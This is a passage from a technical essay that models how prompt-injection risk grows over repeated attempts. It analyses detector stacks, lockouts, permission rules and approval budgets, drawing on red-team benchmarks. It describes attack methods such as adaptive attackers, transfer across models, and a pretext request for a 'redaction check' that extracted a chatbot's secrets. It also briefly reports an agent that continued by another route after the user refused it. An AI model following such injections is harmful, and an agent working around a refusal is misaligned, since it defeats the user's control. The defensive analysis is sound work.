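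The competition also tests the product rule for a single attempt. In the first round, about 180,000 submissions reached the assistant undetected, and the model called the email tool in response to 4% of them. Of the 183,000 that a detector flagged, 19% would have triggered the tool. Multiplying the overall rates of evading detection and triggering the tool, as if the two were independent, predicts that 5.6% of all submissions would do both, but only 2.0% did. Rewording an injection so that it looks harmless to a detector seems to make the model less likely to follow it. Some of the gap may also come from submissions that weren't real attacks, which would pass the detectors without triggering the tool.

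The detectors' misses overlapped somewhat. The organisers later replayed 25,323 attacks that had triggered the tool. The text classifier missed 39.6% of them and one version of TaskTracker missed 23.9%. Both missed 11.0%, compared with the 9.5% expected if they were independent, which is a weak correlation of about 0.07. The gap was proportionally much larger at very low miss rates. The judge alone missed 0.6%, and adding the classifier and two versions of TaskTracker reduced this to 0.2%, compared with the 0.007% expected under independence.

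### Attackers who learn

Most of the departures so far have made attackers less successful than the formulas predict. Learning makes them more successful, because an attacker who finds out why one attempt failed can improve the next one.

The September system card shows how much training can matter. Gray Swan built a stronger version of Shade by training it longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions had trained on the 40 coding scenarios that Anthropic then used for the test. The table gives results for models with extended thinking and without probes.

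| Model | Attempts that succeeded, older Shade | Scenarios broken | Attempts that succeeded, stronger Shade | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

By the simple formula, the older Shade would need about 88 attempts to match the stronger version's chance of success against Opus 5 in a single attempt. An operator who calculated from the older version's 2.68% would have greatly underestimated the risk from the stronger one, even for one attempt.

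The rows for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 partly measure another model. In the older Shade's test, Anthropic's classifiers redirected 57% of Opus 5's requests to Opus 4.8, which is easier to attack. This probably explains why the older Shade did better against Opus 5 in September than in July. In Fable 5.1's test, all of the stronger Shade's successful attacks were on the replacement model. No requests were redirected in the older test of Sonnet 5, and the stronger Shade's success rate against that model was still far higher than the older Shade's.

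The probes reduced the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but Shade still broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. When every target is vulnerable, the curve no longer flattens below 100%, and a fivefold reduction gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions. A real attacker usually doesn't know the exact system, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. These are good reasons not to use 91% as an estimate of everyday risk, but they don't make 2.68% a better estimate, because that figure also depends on how well Gray Swan trained its attacker.

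In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tracked how an attacking language model learns from one attempt to the next. They tested a chatbot with three secrets in its instructions. The attacker wrote ten direct injections per round and kept the five that had come closest to working. It used these, along with the chatbot's replies, to write the next ten. A score from 0 to 1 measured how much leaked, with each secret worth 0.3.

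In one case, the attacker asked for a script that compared configuration files and stored the chatbot's instructions in a variable. The reply contained a fragment of the instructions but no secrets, and the attempt scored 0.10. The attacker then asked for a script to check whether redaction had worked, and said that the check needed the real secrets. This second attempt scored 0.95. Random retries of the first request would not have produced this improvement.

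Deep and colleagues first ran 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, against each defence. All the model-based defences leaked something, but none broke completely. In longer runs, they all eventually reached a score of at least 0.9.

| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Pattern filter and model classifier on the input | 39 |
| Added security rules | 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 84 |
| Stated priority for the operator's instructions | 247 |
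| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |

The timing alone doesn't prove that the attacker learned. An attacker with a constant success rate of 1 in 2,770 would also fail 250 times in a row about 91% of the time, and then break the defence without warning. With only one long run per defence, chance could also have changed the order. The partial scores are better evidence of learning, since they show the attacker building on requests that had nearly worked.

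A chatbot leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks when an output filter blocked any reply containing text from its instructions. However, the evaluation detected leaks by checking for the same text as the filter, so a reply that spelled a secret backwards would have passed the filter and not been counted as a leak. The result therefore shows that the filter reliably stops exact copies, but not whether an attacker could extract a secret in another form. Swept AI, which carried out the evaluation with the University of Michigan, sells tools for verifying such defences.

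Combining the defences helped even without the output filter. Only 23 of 5,000 attacks on this combination leaked anything, and the highest score was 0.10, so no attack extracted a secret. Used alone, each of the five defences in the table failed within 3,000 attacks.

Earlier research cited by Deep and colleagues also found that published defences with strong results on standard benchmarks fail against attackers who adapt to them.

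### Choosing a weak target and practising elsewhere

An attacker who already knows where a system is weak doesn't need to learn during the attack. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time overall, but 4.1% of the time when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. The 4.1% rate is the relevant one for an attacker who can choose where to place the injection.

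Attackers who practise privately on a copy of the assistant also leave the target's operator with little evidence. The operator sees only the few attempts that the attacker expects to work, so it can't tell from the number of blocked attacks how many attempts failed during practice.

An attacker can practise on a model that differs from the target, because attacks written for one model can work on another. *LLMail-Inject* replayed its competition's attacks, which participants had written for Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini, unchanged against other models with no detectors in place. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 22.8% of the time against GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting.

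Attacks still work better against the model they were written for. Anthropic notes that models included in Gray Swan's competitions usually do worse on benchmarks built from those competitions, because participants tailored their attacks to them. The September card therefore leaves those models out. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the published rates then come from attacks written for other models. Someone who tailored attacks to Fable 5.1 would probably succeed more often than the published 0.1% per attempt.

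### When the formula is too high or too low

The email assistant's per-attempt success rate of 0.2% could be an average over ten equally common kinds of injection, nine that never work and one that works 2% of the time. The table shows how the chance of at least one success depends on what an outsider knows.

| Outsider | Emails sent to the company | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one kind at random and keeps using it | 100 | 8.7% |
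| Has a constant 0.2% chance per email, as in the formula | 100 | 18.1% |
| Starts at 0.2% and improves by 2% of the current rate after each failure | 100 | 47% |
| Knows which kind works | 100 | 87% |
| Has practised on a copy until half of the emails work | 1 | 50% |

The formula overstates the risk when p is an average over different targets or methods and the attacker is limited to one of them. It understates the risk when the attacker is better informed, better trained or freer to choose than the people who measured p. In the third row, the success rate is still only 1.4% by the hundredth email, but the total risk is more than twice what the formula predicts.

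The upper limit np has the same weakness, because it holds only if p is the average success rate of this attacker's own attempts. For the outsider who practised on a copy, np calculated from the test rate is 0.2%, but the true risk is 50%. An operator can correct for differences between targets by measuring each one separately. Correcting for a better attacker is harder, because the operator has to test with someone at least as capable as that attacker.

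## The detection rate needed for a risk target

The accumulation formula gives the risk from the success rate per attempt. An operator who has decided how much risk to accept can instead solve it for the success rate, and then work out the detection rate needed.

### From a risk target to a detection rate

Let R be the highest acceptable chance of at least one successful attack in n attempts. Setting 1 − (1 − p)^n equal to R and solving for p gives

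highest acceptable p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n) ≈ R/n

If the company accepts a 1% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, p can be at most 0.01%, or one success in 10,000 attempts. The email assistant's p is 0.2%, which is 20 times too high. At that rate, its risk stays below 1% for only five attempts, and the company receives ten injections a day.

Dividing the acceptable p by the obedience rate s gives the share of attacks that the detectors may jointly miss. With s at 20%, this is 0.01% / 20% = 0.05%, so a single detector would have to catch 99.95% of injections. If L equally good detectors miss attacks independently, each may miss

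m = (p/s)^(1/L)

With two detectors, the allowed miss rate for each is the square root of 0.0005, or 2.2%, so each has to catch 97.8% of injection attempts. With three, each has to catch 92%.

Across 1,000 attempts, the same 1% target requires a detection rate of 99.995% from one detector or 99.3% from each of two. When the number of attempts increases tenfold, the permitted miss rate falls by a factor of ten for a single detector, but only by √10, or about three, for each of two.

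A target stated over 100 attempts assumes only a moderately patient attacker. In *LLMail-Inject*, teams that eventually got past the language-model judge averaged between 225 and 677 failed attempts before succeeding, depending on the competition level.

A more resistant model also makes the target easier to meet. If both of the email assistant's detectors stay at 90%, the model's obedience rate would have to fall from 20% to 1%. Gray Swan's September benchmark measured a rate of 0.1% for Fable 5.1. At that rate, a single 90% detector would be enough for 100 attempts, though attacks tailored to that model would probably succeed more often.

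### How close detectors come

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on pairs of web pages that differ only in whether they contain an injection. Most of the injections came from live websites. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector they trained on such pairs, had the best results. Its published accuracy and false-alarm rate imply that it caught 98.0% of injections in HTML pages and flagged 1.35% of clean pages. On the same pages in Markdown, a simpler text format, it caught 93.8% and flagged 7.4% of clean pages. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general-purpose models prompted to act as detectors, caught 96.5% on HTML but flagged 14.3% of clean pages.

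The best detector barely reaches 97.8%, the rate each of two independent detectors would need for 100 attempts, and it does so on only one page format. No detector in the study comes near 99.95%.

These rates also come from attacks that nobody had revised to get past the detector. Chen and colleagues built an automated attacker that starts with an injection from the benchmark and rewrites it after each failure, based on the agent's response. They ran it against an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with BrowseSafe-Guard screening the pages. The detector blocked 94.53% of the original injections, yet the attacker succeeded on 60.35% of tasks within eight attempts and 84.18% within 64.

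If the detector had kept missing 5.47% of injections, success within eight attempts could not have exceeded 44% (8 × 5.47%), even if the agent had followed every injection that got through. The detector must therefore have missed a larger share of the rewritten injections. The required rates have to hold for those later attempts too, so an operator can't use a test on fixed attacks to show that a stack meets its target.

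### What correlation does to the requirement

The 97.8% figure also assumes that the two detectors miss attacks independently. In tests on fixed actions, Yang found that two language-model judges were worth about 1.3 independent layers. With that value in place of L,

m = 0.0005^(1/1.3) ≈ 0.3%

and each judge has to catch about 99.7% of attacks. Across all the pairs of judges, with escalations counted as misses, the requirement runs from 99.5% to 99.8%. For a set of rules paired with a judge, it is between 97.4% and 98.3%, close to the independent case.

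Yang measured most of these values on checks that missed roughly 10% of dangerous actions. Applying them to checks that miss 0.3% is an assumption, and the answer depends on how the overlap changes as detectors improve. If the value stays at 1.3 layers, the second judge misses half of what the first one misses when both have a 10% miss rate, but only 17% when both have a 0.3% miss rate. If the correlation ρ stayed at 0.43 instead, the second judge would still miss about 43%, and each would need to catch 99.88%, so adding the second judge would barely lower the 99.95% requirement on the first.

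Adding layers of the same kinds may not close the gap. Yang's full stack of rules and four judges missed 0.36% of dangerous actions, about seven times the 0.05% that the 100-attempt target allows. That estimate rests on only two misses, and no attacker had chosen the actions to get past the stack. Yang warns operators not to treat a value near two layers as protection against an attacker who aims for the actions that every layer misses.

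Running one detector on several versions of the same page also catches fewer injections than it would if its misses on each version were independent. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weights model, caught 73.7% of injections in its best format and 87.7% when an alarm on any of three formats counted as a detection. Multiplying its miss rates on the three formats gives a predicted miss rate of 2.6%, or a detection rate of 97.4%.

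### Cutting off an attacker after a detection

So far, we have assumed that attackers face no penalty for a detected attempt. With a lockout, the system blocks a sender, account or source after a set number of detections, so the number of attempts an attacker can make depends on how often the detectors catch them.

Take a single text classifier in front of the model, and a lockout at the first detection. Each attempt can end in one of three ways:

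- the classifier flags it, with probability d, and the attacker loses access
- it gets past the classifier and the model follows it, with probability ms
- it gets past the classifier but the model ignores it, with probability m(1 − s), and the attacker can try again

Let Q be the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds before a detection. An ignored attempt leaves the attacker where they started, so

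Q = ms + m(1 − s)Q

Collecting the terms in Q, and using the fact that 1 − m = d, gives

Q = ms / (ms + d)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. An attacker who plans 10,000 attempts has almost the same chance of succeeding as one who plans to continue until something works, because a detection or a success will almost certainly end the series long before the 10,000th attempt.

With lockout and an obedience rate of 20%, the classifier has to catch about 95.2% of injections to keep Q at 1%. Without lockout, it would have to catch 99.95% to meet the same target over 100 attempts, and more over any longer series.

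This large gain requires the detector to read the injection before the model does. An action check on its own examines only injections that the model follows. Ignored injections never trigger an alarm, so the attacker can keep trying until the model follows one, and Q is then the check's miss rate. An action check therefore needs a 99% detection rate to meet the same target. Without lockout, a single detector has the same effect in either position.

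For a stack with several detectors, the formula becomes

Q = p / (p + D)

where D is the share of all attempts that any detector flags. The email assistant's detectors flag 91.8% of attempts and let 0.2% succeed, so Q is 0.002 / 0.920 = 0.22%. An outsider with one address has less chance of success in an unlimited series than in two attempts without lockout.

If the company cuts off the sender only at the c-th detection, each earlier detection returns the attacker to the same position with one strike fewer. The attacker fails only by losing all c rounds, so

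success before the c-th detection = 1 − (1 − Q)^c

With three strikes, the chance is 0.65%, still within the 1% target. In effect, the accumulation formula now uses c, which the operator chooses, instead of n.

The email assistant's low Q also depends on the classifier reading everything. If it doesn't read attachments, only the action check can catch injections hidden there, and the attacker's chance rises to 10% with one strike. Lockout also doesn't help much against attackers who have practised on a copy of the assistant until half of their emails work, because they will often succeed on the first attempt.

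### Limits on failed logins

Login systems already apply the same idea by limiting failed attempts. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the American standards institute, require government systems to disable a password, code generator or other means of signing in to an account after at most 100 consecutive failures, unless a stricter rule applies.

NIST chose a limit of 100 tries to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering an account, and gives six-digit codes as its example. An attacker who tries 100 of the million possible codes has a 0.01% chance of guessing correctly. The same number of tries would give the outsider an 18.1% chance against the email assistant. The limit works for codes because each guess is very unlikely to succeed, and an operator of an AI system shouldn't copy it unless the same is true of each attack.

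NIST's rules for fingerprints and faces are closer to the company's problem. A system may mistake one person for another at most once in 10,000 comparisons. After five consecutive failures, it must delay each further attempt by at least 30 seconds, and after 50 it must stop entirely. These limits rise to ten and 100 if the system can also recognise fakes such as photographs. Over 100 attempts, the chance of a false match is at most 100 × 0.01% = 1%, which equals the company's target and allowable success rate.

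British guidance favours lower limits on password attempts. The data protection regulator's page *Brute force attacks* cites National Cyber Security Centre advice to allow between five and ten attempts, and suggests increasing delays between them. An older government guide, *Password guidance*, suggests around ten. A total of five attempts would keep the email assistant's risk within 1%, and ten would raise it to 2%.

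Some limits restrict the rate of attempts but not the total. In *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, the software security group OWASP asks for no more than 100 failures per hour on one account. That allows 2,400 failures a day, enough to give an attacker an over 99% chance of succeeding against the email assistant.

Failures are also easier to count for logins than for prompt injection. A login system can determine with certainty whether a password was wrong, so it counts every failure. The email assistant doesn't count the 8% of injections that the model ignores, and it wrongly counts some harmless messages. NIST also advises systems to reset the count after a successful login, because the correct password is evidence that the earlier failures came from the account's owner. A harmless message provides no such evidence, and if it reset the count, an attacker could send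 one after every detection and never lose access.

### The price of another identity

Lockout limits the attempts made under one identity, so an attacker with many identities can get around it. With one strike per identity, the chance that at least one of k identities succeeds is 1 − (1 − Q)^k. For the email assistant and 100 disposable identities, this is

1 − (1 − 0.0022)^100 ≈ 19.6%

This is slightly more than the 18.1% for 100 attempts without lockout, because an identity lasts 1.09 attempts on average. Just five identities are enough to bring the risk slightly above 1%.

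On average, the attacker would need 1/Q, or about 460, identities to succeed. The operator can therefore estimate the cost of a successful attack as

expected cost ≈ price of one identity / Q

Suppose the assistant were a public service that required each user to confirm a phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for a text-message verification in the year to July 2025. Buying 460 verifications would cost about $120 at the American price of $0.26, $46 at the British price of $0.10, and about $2,270 at the Japanese price of $4.93.

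The researchers attribute high prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. But on many platforms an account registered in one country works in another, so the price tends to be that of the cheapest country the operator accepts. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large supplier and over 90% with another.

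Attackers already use disposable accounts on this scale for other purposes. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, so they could train their own models on its answers. Commercial resellers ran many of these accounts, replaced any that Anthropic banned, and in one case managed more than 20,000 at once. Anthropic connected some accounts through shared payment methods and coordinated timing. If a company could link the attacker's 100 accounts after the first detection, the risk would fall from 19.6% back towards 0.22%.

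### Why lockout works poorly for indirect injection

A signed-in user who attacks the system directly risks losing their account. An employee's account is hard to replace, and a paying customer needs a new payment method to open another. Indirect injection doesn't require an account on the target system. An outsider can create another email address or web page for almost nothing, and the company can't block every unknown sender without losing mail from new customers.

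The attacker may not own the source of an injection. Chen and colleagues include injections in forums and shared documents, where strangers can add text to a page that people have good reason to read. If a company blocks a whole forum after one hostile post, its staff lose access to the other posts, and the attacker can still post elsewhere.

Cutting off the user whose assistant read the injection would be worse, because an outsider could then disable any employee's assistant by sending a few injections that the classifier is sure to catch. Login systems have the same weakness. Microsoft's *Set the account lockout threshold to recommended value* notes that a limit on failed logins almost eliminates automated guessing, but that an attacker can fail on purpose to lock out every user in an organisation. Most automatic lockouts are temporary for this reason, according to the security requirements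 reproduced in CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*.

For the email assistant, it therefore makes sense to use lockout against employees' accounts and known business partners, but to assume no lockout when setting the detection rate for mail from strangers.

### False alarms and honest users

Lockout also turns false alarms into lost access. If the stack falsely flags a share F of harmless requests, a user who makes N requests loses access under a one-strike rule with probability

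1 − (1 − F)^N

The email assistant's combined false-alarm rate, F, is 1.99%, so 87% of users would lose access within 100 harmless requests. For only 1% of users to lose access within 100 requests, F would have to be about 0.01%. The calculation is the same as for successful attacks, with harmless requests in place of attempts. For incoming mail, the company would block up to 199 honest senders a day to stop about nine attackers.

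Additional strikes help honest users far more than attackers, because an honest user loses access only after several unlikely alarms, while an attacker triggers an alarm on almost every attempt. Under a three-strike rule, 32% of honest users would still lose access within 100 requests at the current false-alarm rate. Keeping that share at 1% would require a false-alarm rate F of about 0.44%, over 40 times the rate that a one-strike rule permits. Moving from one strike to three only triples the attacker's chance of success, from 0.22% to 0.65%.

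The calculation assumes false alarms are spread evenly across users, but someone who writes about security every day may trigger three in a morning. If strikes never expire, almost every regular user will eventually accumulate three, but if they expire after a month, an attacker who stops at two can start again the next month.

A warning and a way to appeal reduce the harm. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations among its reasons for banning an account and offers an appeal form. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures cover every kind of violation. The overturned bans equal about 11% of appeals and 0.4% of bans, but neither percentage reliably estimates how many bans were wrongful, because honest users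 may give up without appealing.

### Other ways to lower the number of attempts

An operator can limit attempts without waiting for a detection. For example, the assistant might read only the first few messages from a new sender until an employee replies. This limit also counts injections that the model ignores, which lockout doesn't. Like lockout, it is weak when an attacker can get a new address for free.

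Attempt limits are also useful when the last layer is a person. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a compromised agent could keep asking a reviewer to approve harmful actions. They assumed that the reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests at first, and that this rate falls by 7% of its current value with each further request. Leaving aside fatigue from ordinary approvals, the chance of at least one harmful request getting through would be 41% within three attempts and 99% within ten. They propose an approval budget, which automatically denies further requests in the same session after a fixed number. With a budget of one, the risk would be 10%. A fixed budget limits the agent's chances whatever the reviewer's actual error rates are.

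Slower feedback limits how many attempts an attacker can make in a given time. A 30-second wait between attempts allows 2,880 a day, and an hour's wait allows 24. Less informative feedback makes each failure less useful to the attacker. The automated attacker in *BrowseSafe++* had access to the agent's whole response and a list of the unmet parts of its own goal. Chen and colleagues tested it against seven agents without BrowseSafe-Guard. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, compared with 30.66% to 95.41% after up to 64 attempts with this feedback. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of extra attempts.

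The size of the benefit depends on how much the attacker would otherwise learn. The outsider in the earlier example, who improved slightly after each failure, had a 47% chance of success within 100 emails, equivalent to about 310 attempts at a constant 0.2%. The assistant could instead send the same neutral reply, or none, whether a detector had blocked the email or the model had ignored it. If that stopped the outsider from learning anything, the chance would fall to 18.1%. Hiding the reason for a failure wouldn't affect an attacker who could practise on a copy of the system.

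Faster detector updates limit how long a successful injection remains useful. Suppose an attacker finds one that works half the time and sends it to 1,000 users a day for ten days. Without an update, the vendor should expect 5,000 breaches. If the vendor notices the attack and blocks it after one day, the expected number is 500. The benefit lasts only until the attacker finds a variant that the updated detector misses, so the time between variants matters as much as the speed of the update.

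### Required rates by arrangement

The table gives the detection rates needed for a 1% risk target when the model follows 20% of the injections that reach it. In the single-detector case, the detector screens text before the model reads it. The two-detector case adds an action check with the same detection rate. The correlated column assumes the pair works as well as 1.3 independent layers. That assumption is best supported for a lockout at the first detection, where the pair meets the target even if each detector misses about 9% of attacks, close to the miss rates Yang measured. The detectors must achieve these rates on the attacks the attacker actually sends.

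| Arrangement | Email assistant's risk now | One detector | Each of two, independent | Each of two, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts, no lockout | 2.0% | 99.5% | 92.9% | 98.3% |
| 100 attempts, no lockout | 18.1% | 99.95% | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 attempts, no lockout | 86.5% | 99.995% | 99.3% | 99.95% |
| Lockout at first detection, one identity | 0.22% | 95.2% | 79.6% | 90.6% |
| Lockout at third detection, one identity | 0.65% | 98.3% | 87.7% | 95.8% |
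| Lockout at first detection, 100 identities | 19.6% | 99.95% | 97.8% | 99.7% |

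## How permissions and system design change the requirement

The email assistant needs better detectors as the number of attempts grows, because each detector can miss any injection. An operator can relax that requirement by limiting what the assistant can do.

### Fixed rules and repeated attempts

Suppose the company adds a rule, written in ordinary code, that the assistant can send mail and files only to company addresses. If the code is correct, an injection telling the assistant to forward confidential mail to an outsider will fail no matter how many times the attacker repeats it. But the rule doesn't stop an injection that makes the assistant send a colleague a false payment instruction, because the colleague's address is permitted.

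Let g be the share of attackers whose goal the rule still permits, and p the chance that one of their attempts gets past the model and any detectors. Across all attackers,

success within n attempts = g × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

The term in brackets approaches 1 as n grows, so the risk levels off at g. The table assumes that g is 5%, which is also hypothetical. Without detectors, p is the obedience rate of 20%.

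| Attempts | Detectors only | Rule only | Rule and detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 86.5% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

From about 26 attempts onwards, the rule alone protects better than the two detectors alone. The rule also lowers the detection rate needed. To keep the risk within 1% over 100 attempts, p can be as high as 0.22% with the rule, compared with 0.01% without it. Two independent detectors would each have to catch 89.4% of injections instead of 97.8%, so the existing 90% detectors are good enough. If g were 1% or less, the company would meet the target without detectors, regardless of the number of attempts.

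These figures are averages over attackers. An attacker whose goal the rule permits still has an 18.1% chance of succeeding within 100 emails, and one who doesn't care which harm they cause will choose a goal the rule permits. The company therefore needs a separate risk target for the harms its rules don't prevent.

The curve levels off only if the rule blocks the same goals on every attempt. Suppose the company also lets the assistant reply to an outsider when the user asks for a reply, which happens for 5% of incoming messages. An injection could then add confidential text to the reply. Each new email independently has a 5% chance of coinciding with such a request, so the success rate per attempt is 0.05 × 0.2% = 0.01%. The chance of at least one success is then 1% within 100 attempts and 63% within 10,000.

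### A comparison on real models

Aljumaily and colleagues compared fixed rules with probabilistic defences, using both real models and simulation. The real-model runs used two small open-weights models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 13 tasks with 12 tools. Some tools could send mail, run commands or change the settings of industrial equipment. In each attack episode, the model read a tool result containing an injection, then proposed actions, and a separate program checked whether any unauthorised action had taken effect. They tested each defence in 156 attack episodes per model.

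The probabilistic defences were a warning in the prompt, spotlighting (which marks outside text so the model can recognise it) and a detector, which was the same model prompted to act as a classifier. The weakest fixed rule was a tool list, which allows only the tools a task needs. Argument checks also restrict details such as recipients and file paths. The strongest rule, task-bound permissions, allows only the actions the user's request authorises and blocks outgoing messages containing confidential data.

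| Defence | 1.5B model proposes attacker's action | Action goes through | 7B model proposes attacker's action | Action goes through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Tool list | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Argument checks, hardened | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
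| Task-bound permissions | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |
| Permissions, spotlighting and detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Task-bound permissions blocked most attacks without making the models more resistant. The models still proposed the attacker's action in most episodes, but only 2 of 156 attacks succeeded against the smaller model and 12 of 156 against the larger one. All 14 successes came from a single task, in which the injection made the agent write a false pressure status in a report that it had permission to write. Each task had 12 episodes, so the larger model must have complied in every episode of that task. Its 7.7% attack success rate therefore comes entirely from one task in 13, and a different set of tasks would give a different figure.

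The permissions also used the same list of authorised actions as the program that scored the attacks, so their near-perfect record on forbidden actions is partly a result of how the test was set up, as Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge. The permissions caused little loss of function on these tasks. The larger model completed 99% of harmless tasks with or without them. The smaller model completed 71% with them and 50% without, because the rules also blocked its own mistakes.

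The researchers then estimated the risk over ten attempts for an attacker who picks the best type of attack against each defence. They applied the accumulation formula to each task's measured success rate and averaged the results, but did not run sequences of ten attempts.

| Defence | 1.5B, one attempt | 1.5B, ten attempts | 7B, one attempt | 7B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
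| Warning | 67% | 91% | 77% | 85% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 52% | 84% | 44% | 60% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 21% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Argument checks, hardened | 12% | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Task-bound permissions | 4% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Permissions, spotlighting and detector | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Over repeated attempts, the attack success rate levels off at one task in 13 with permissions, but it also levels off with some of the probabilistic defences. With only a warning, the 7B model's rate rises from 77% to 85%, or 11 tasks in 13, because the attacks never worked on the other two. A better attack might succeed on those two tasks, but no rewording would get a forbidden action past a correct rule.

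The estimate assumes that repeated attempts at the same task are independent. In a separate test on the smaller model, the researchers sent each prompt twice and found a dispersion ratio of 1.24, where 1 would mean independence. They call this close to independent, but on the usual definition it implies a correlation of about 0.24 between the two answers, which isn't negligible. By their estimate, an attacker who re-sent the best type of prompt ten times would succeed against the undefended model 93.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% under independence.

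With the detector, no attack on the larger model succeeded in 156 episodes, which is better than the researchers had assumed in their simulation. However, a true success rate of about 2% would also be consistent with that result, and would give an 18% risk of at least one success in ten attempts. More importantly, all the attacks were static, so nobody rewrote them after a failure. When Chen and colleagues let an attacker rewrite injections, their detector missed far more of the rewritten versions than of the originals. The comparison also provides no evidence about frontier models.

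### Simulated attackers

The simulation covers two attackers that the real-model runs left out. One adapts over up to 25 attempts. The other has a fully compromised model that follows every injection and tries every attack in the researchers' collection. All the figures below depend on assumptions about how models and detectors behave. Harm is the severity of the worst action in each episode, averaged across episodes, on a scale from 0 to 10.

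| Defence (simulated) | One attempt | 25 adaptive attempts | Compromised model | Harm, compromised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and detector | 7% | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Tool list | 53% | 85% | 92% | 7.08 |
| Argument checks, hardened | 15% | 31% | 62% | 2.92 |
| Task-bound permissions | 4% | 8% | 23% | 0.69 |
| Permissions, spotlighting and detector | 0% | 8% | 23% | 0.69 |

The 100% figure for the detector follows from an assumption that the detector weakens with every attempt, but the result on the larger real model contradicts that assumption. The figures for permissions depend less on such assumptions because the compromised model already obeys every injection. Adding spotlighting and a detector to the permissions reduced single-attempt attack success from 3.9% to 0.3% but left both long-run figures unchanged.

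Permissions flatten the curve, but at a level that depends on the attacker. The adaptive attacker succeeded on one task in 13 and the compromised model on three in 13, because the compromised model tried more kinds of permitted but harmful action.

### Human approval

Aljumaily and colleagues also simulated a person who approves or refuses the agent's actions. They assumed a fresh reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests and gets worse as requests accumulate. Without fixed rules, a compromised model that kept sending requests got a severe action approved in every episode. With a reviewer who never tires, this still happened in 92.6% of episodes, because each request had a small chance of being approved.

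Aljumaily and colleagues propose an approval budget, which restores a limit by capping requests per episode. The figures again depend on assumptions about the reviewer.

| Cap on requests (simulated, no fixed rules) | Episodes with a severe action | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No cap | 100% | 99.5% |

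When task-bound permissions were in place, asking the reviewer about only the most severe actions added no protection, because the rules had already blocked them. Asking about less severe actions once the agent had read outside text was more useful. In the simulation, this reduced the compromised model's success rate from 23.1% to 8.7% and required about 0.6 requests to the reviewer per harmless task.

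The assumed 90% is far above the 13.6% Anthropic measured among its paid testers. At 13.6%, a single request would get through 86% of the time, so even a cap of one request would give little protection. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the 97% doesn't measure how often people approve dangerous ones.

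Claude Code also returns decisions to the user after auto mode's classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Repeated injection attempts could therefore end up being reviewed by a person, who may block far fewer dangerous commands than the 89% the classifier blocked. The repeated blocks should make that person more suspicious than the testers were, but the study didn't test this.

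Many approval prompts give people too little information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a practitioner describes refusing several requests, after which the agent continued with a different approach.

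Users can write fixed rules in advance, but may avoid committing to them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group let 148 excessive actions go ahead, 133 of them with a participant's approval. It blocked a share of excessive actions about 20 percentage points lower than people who had no rules and decided on each action separately. The study involved no attacker, but it shows that the protection an "ask" rule gives depends on how often the reviewer makes mistakes.

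### Expected loss

Permissions can also reduce the damage from a successful attack. If L is the average loss from a success,

expected loss per attempt = p × L

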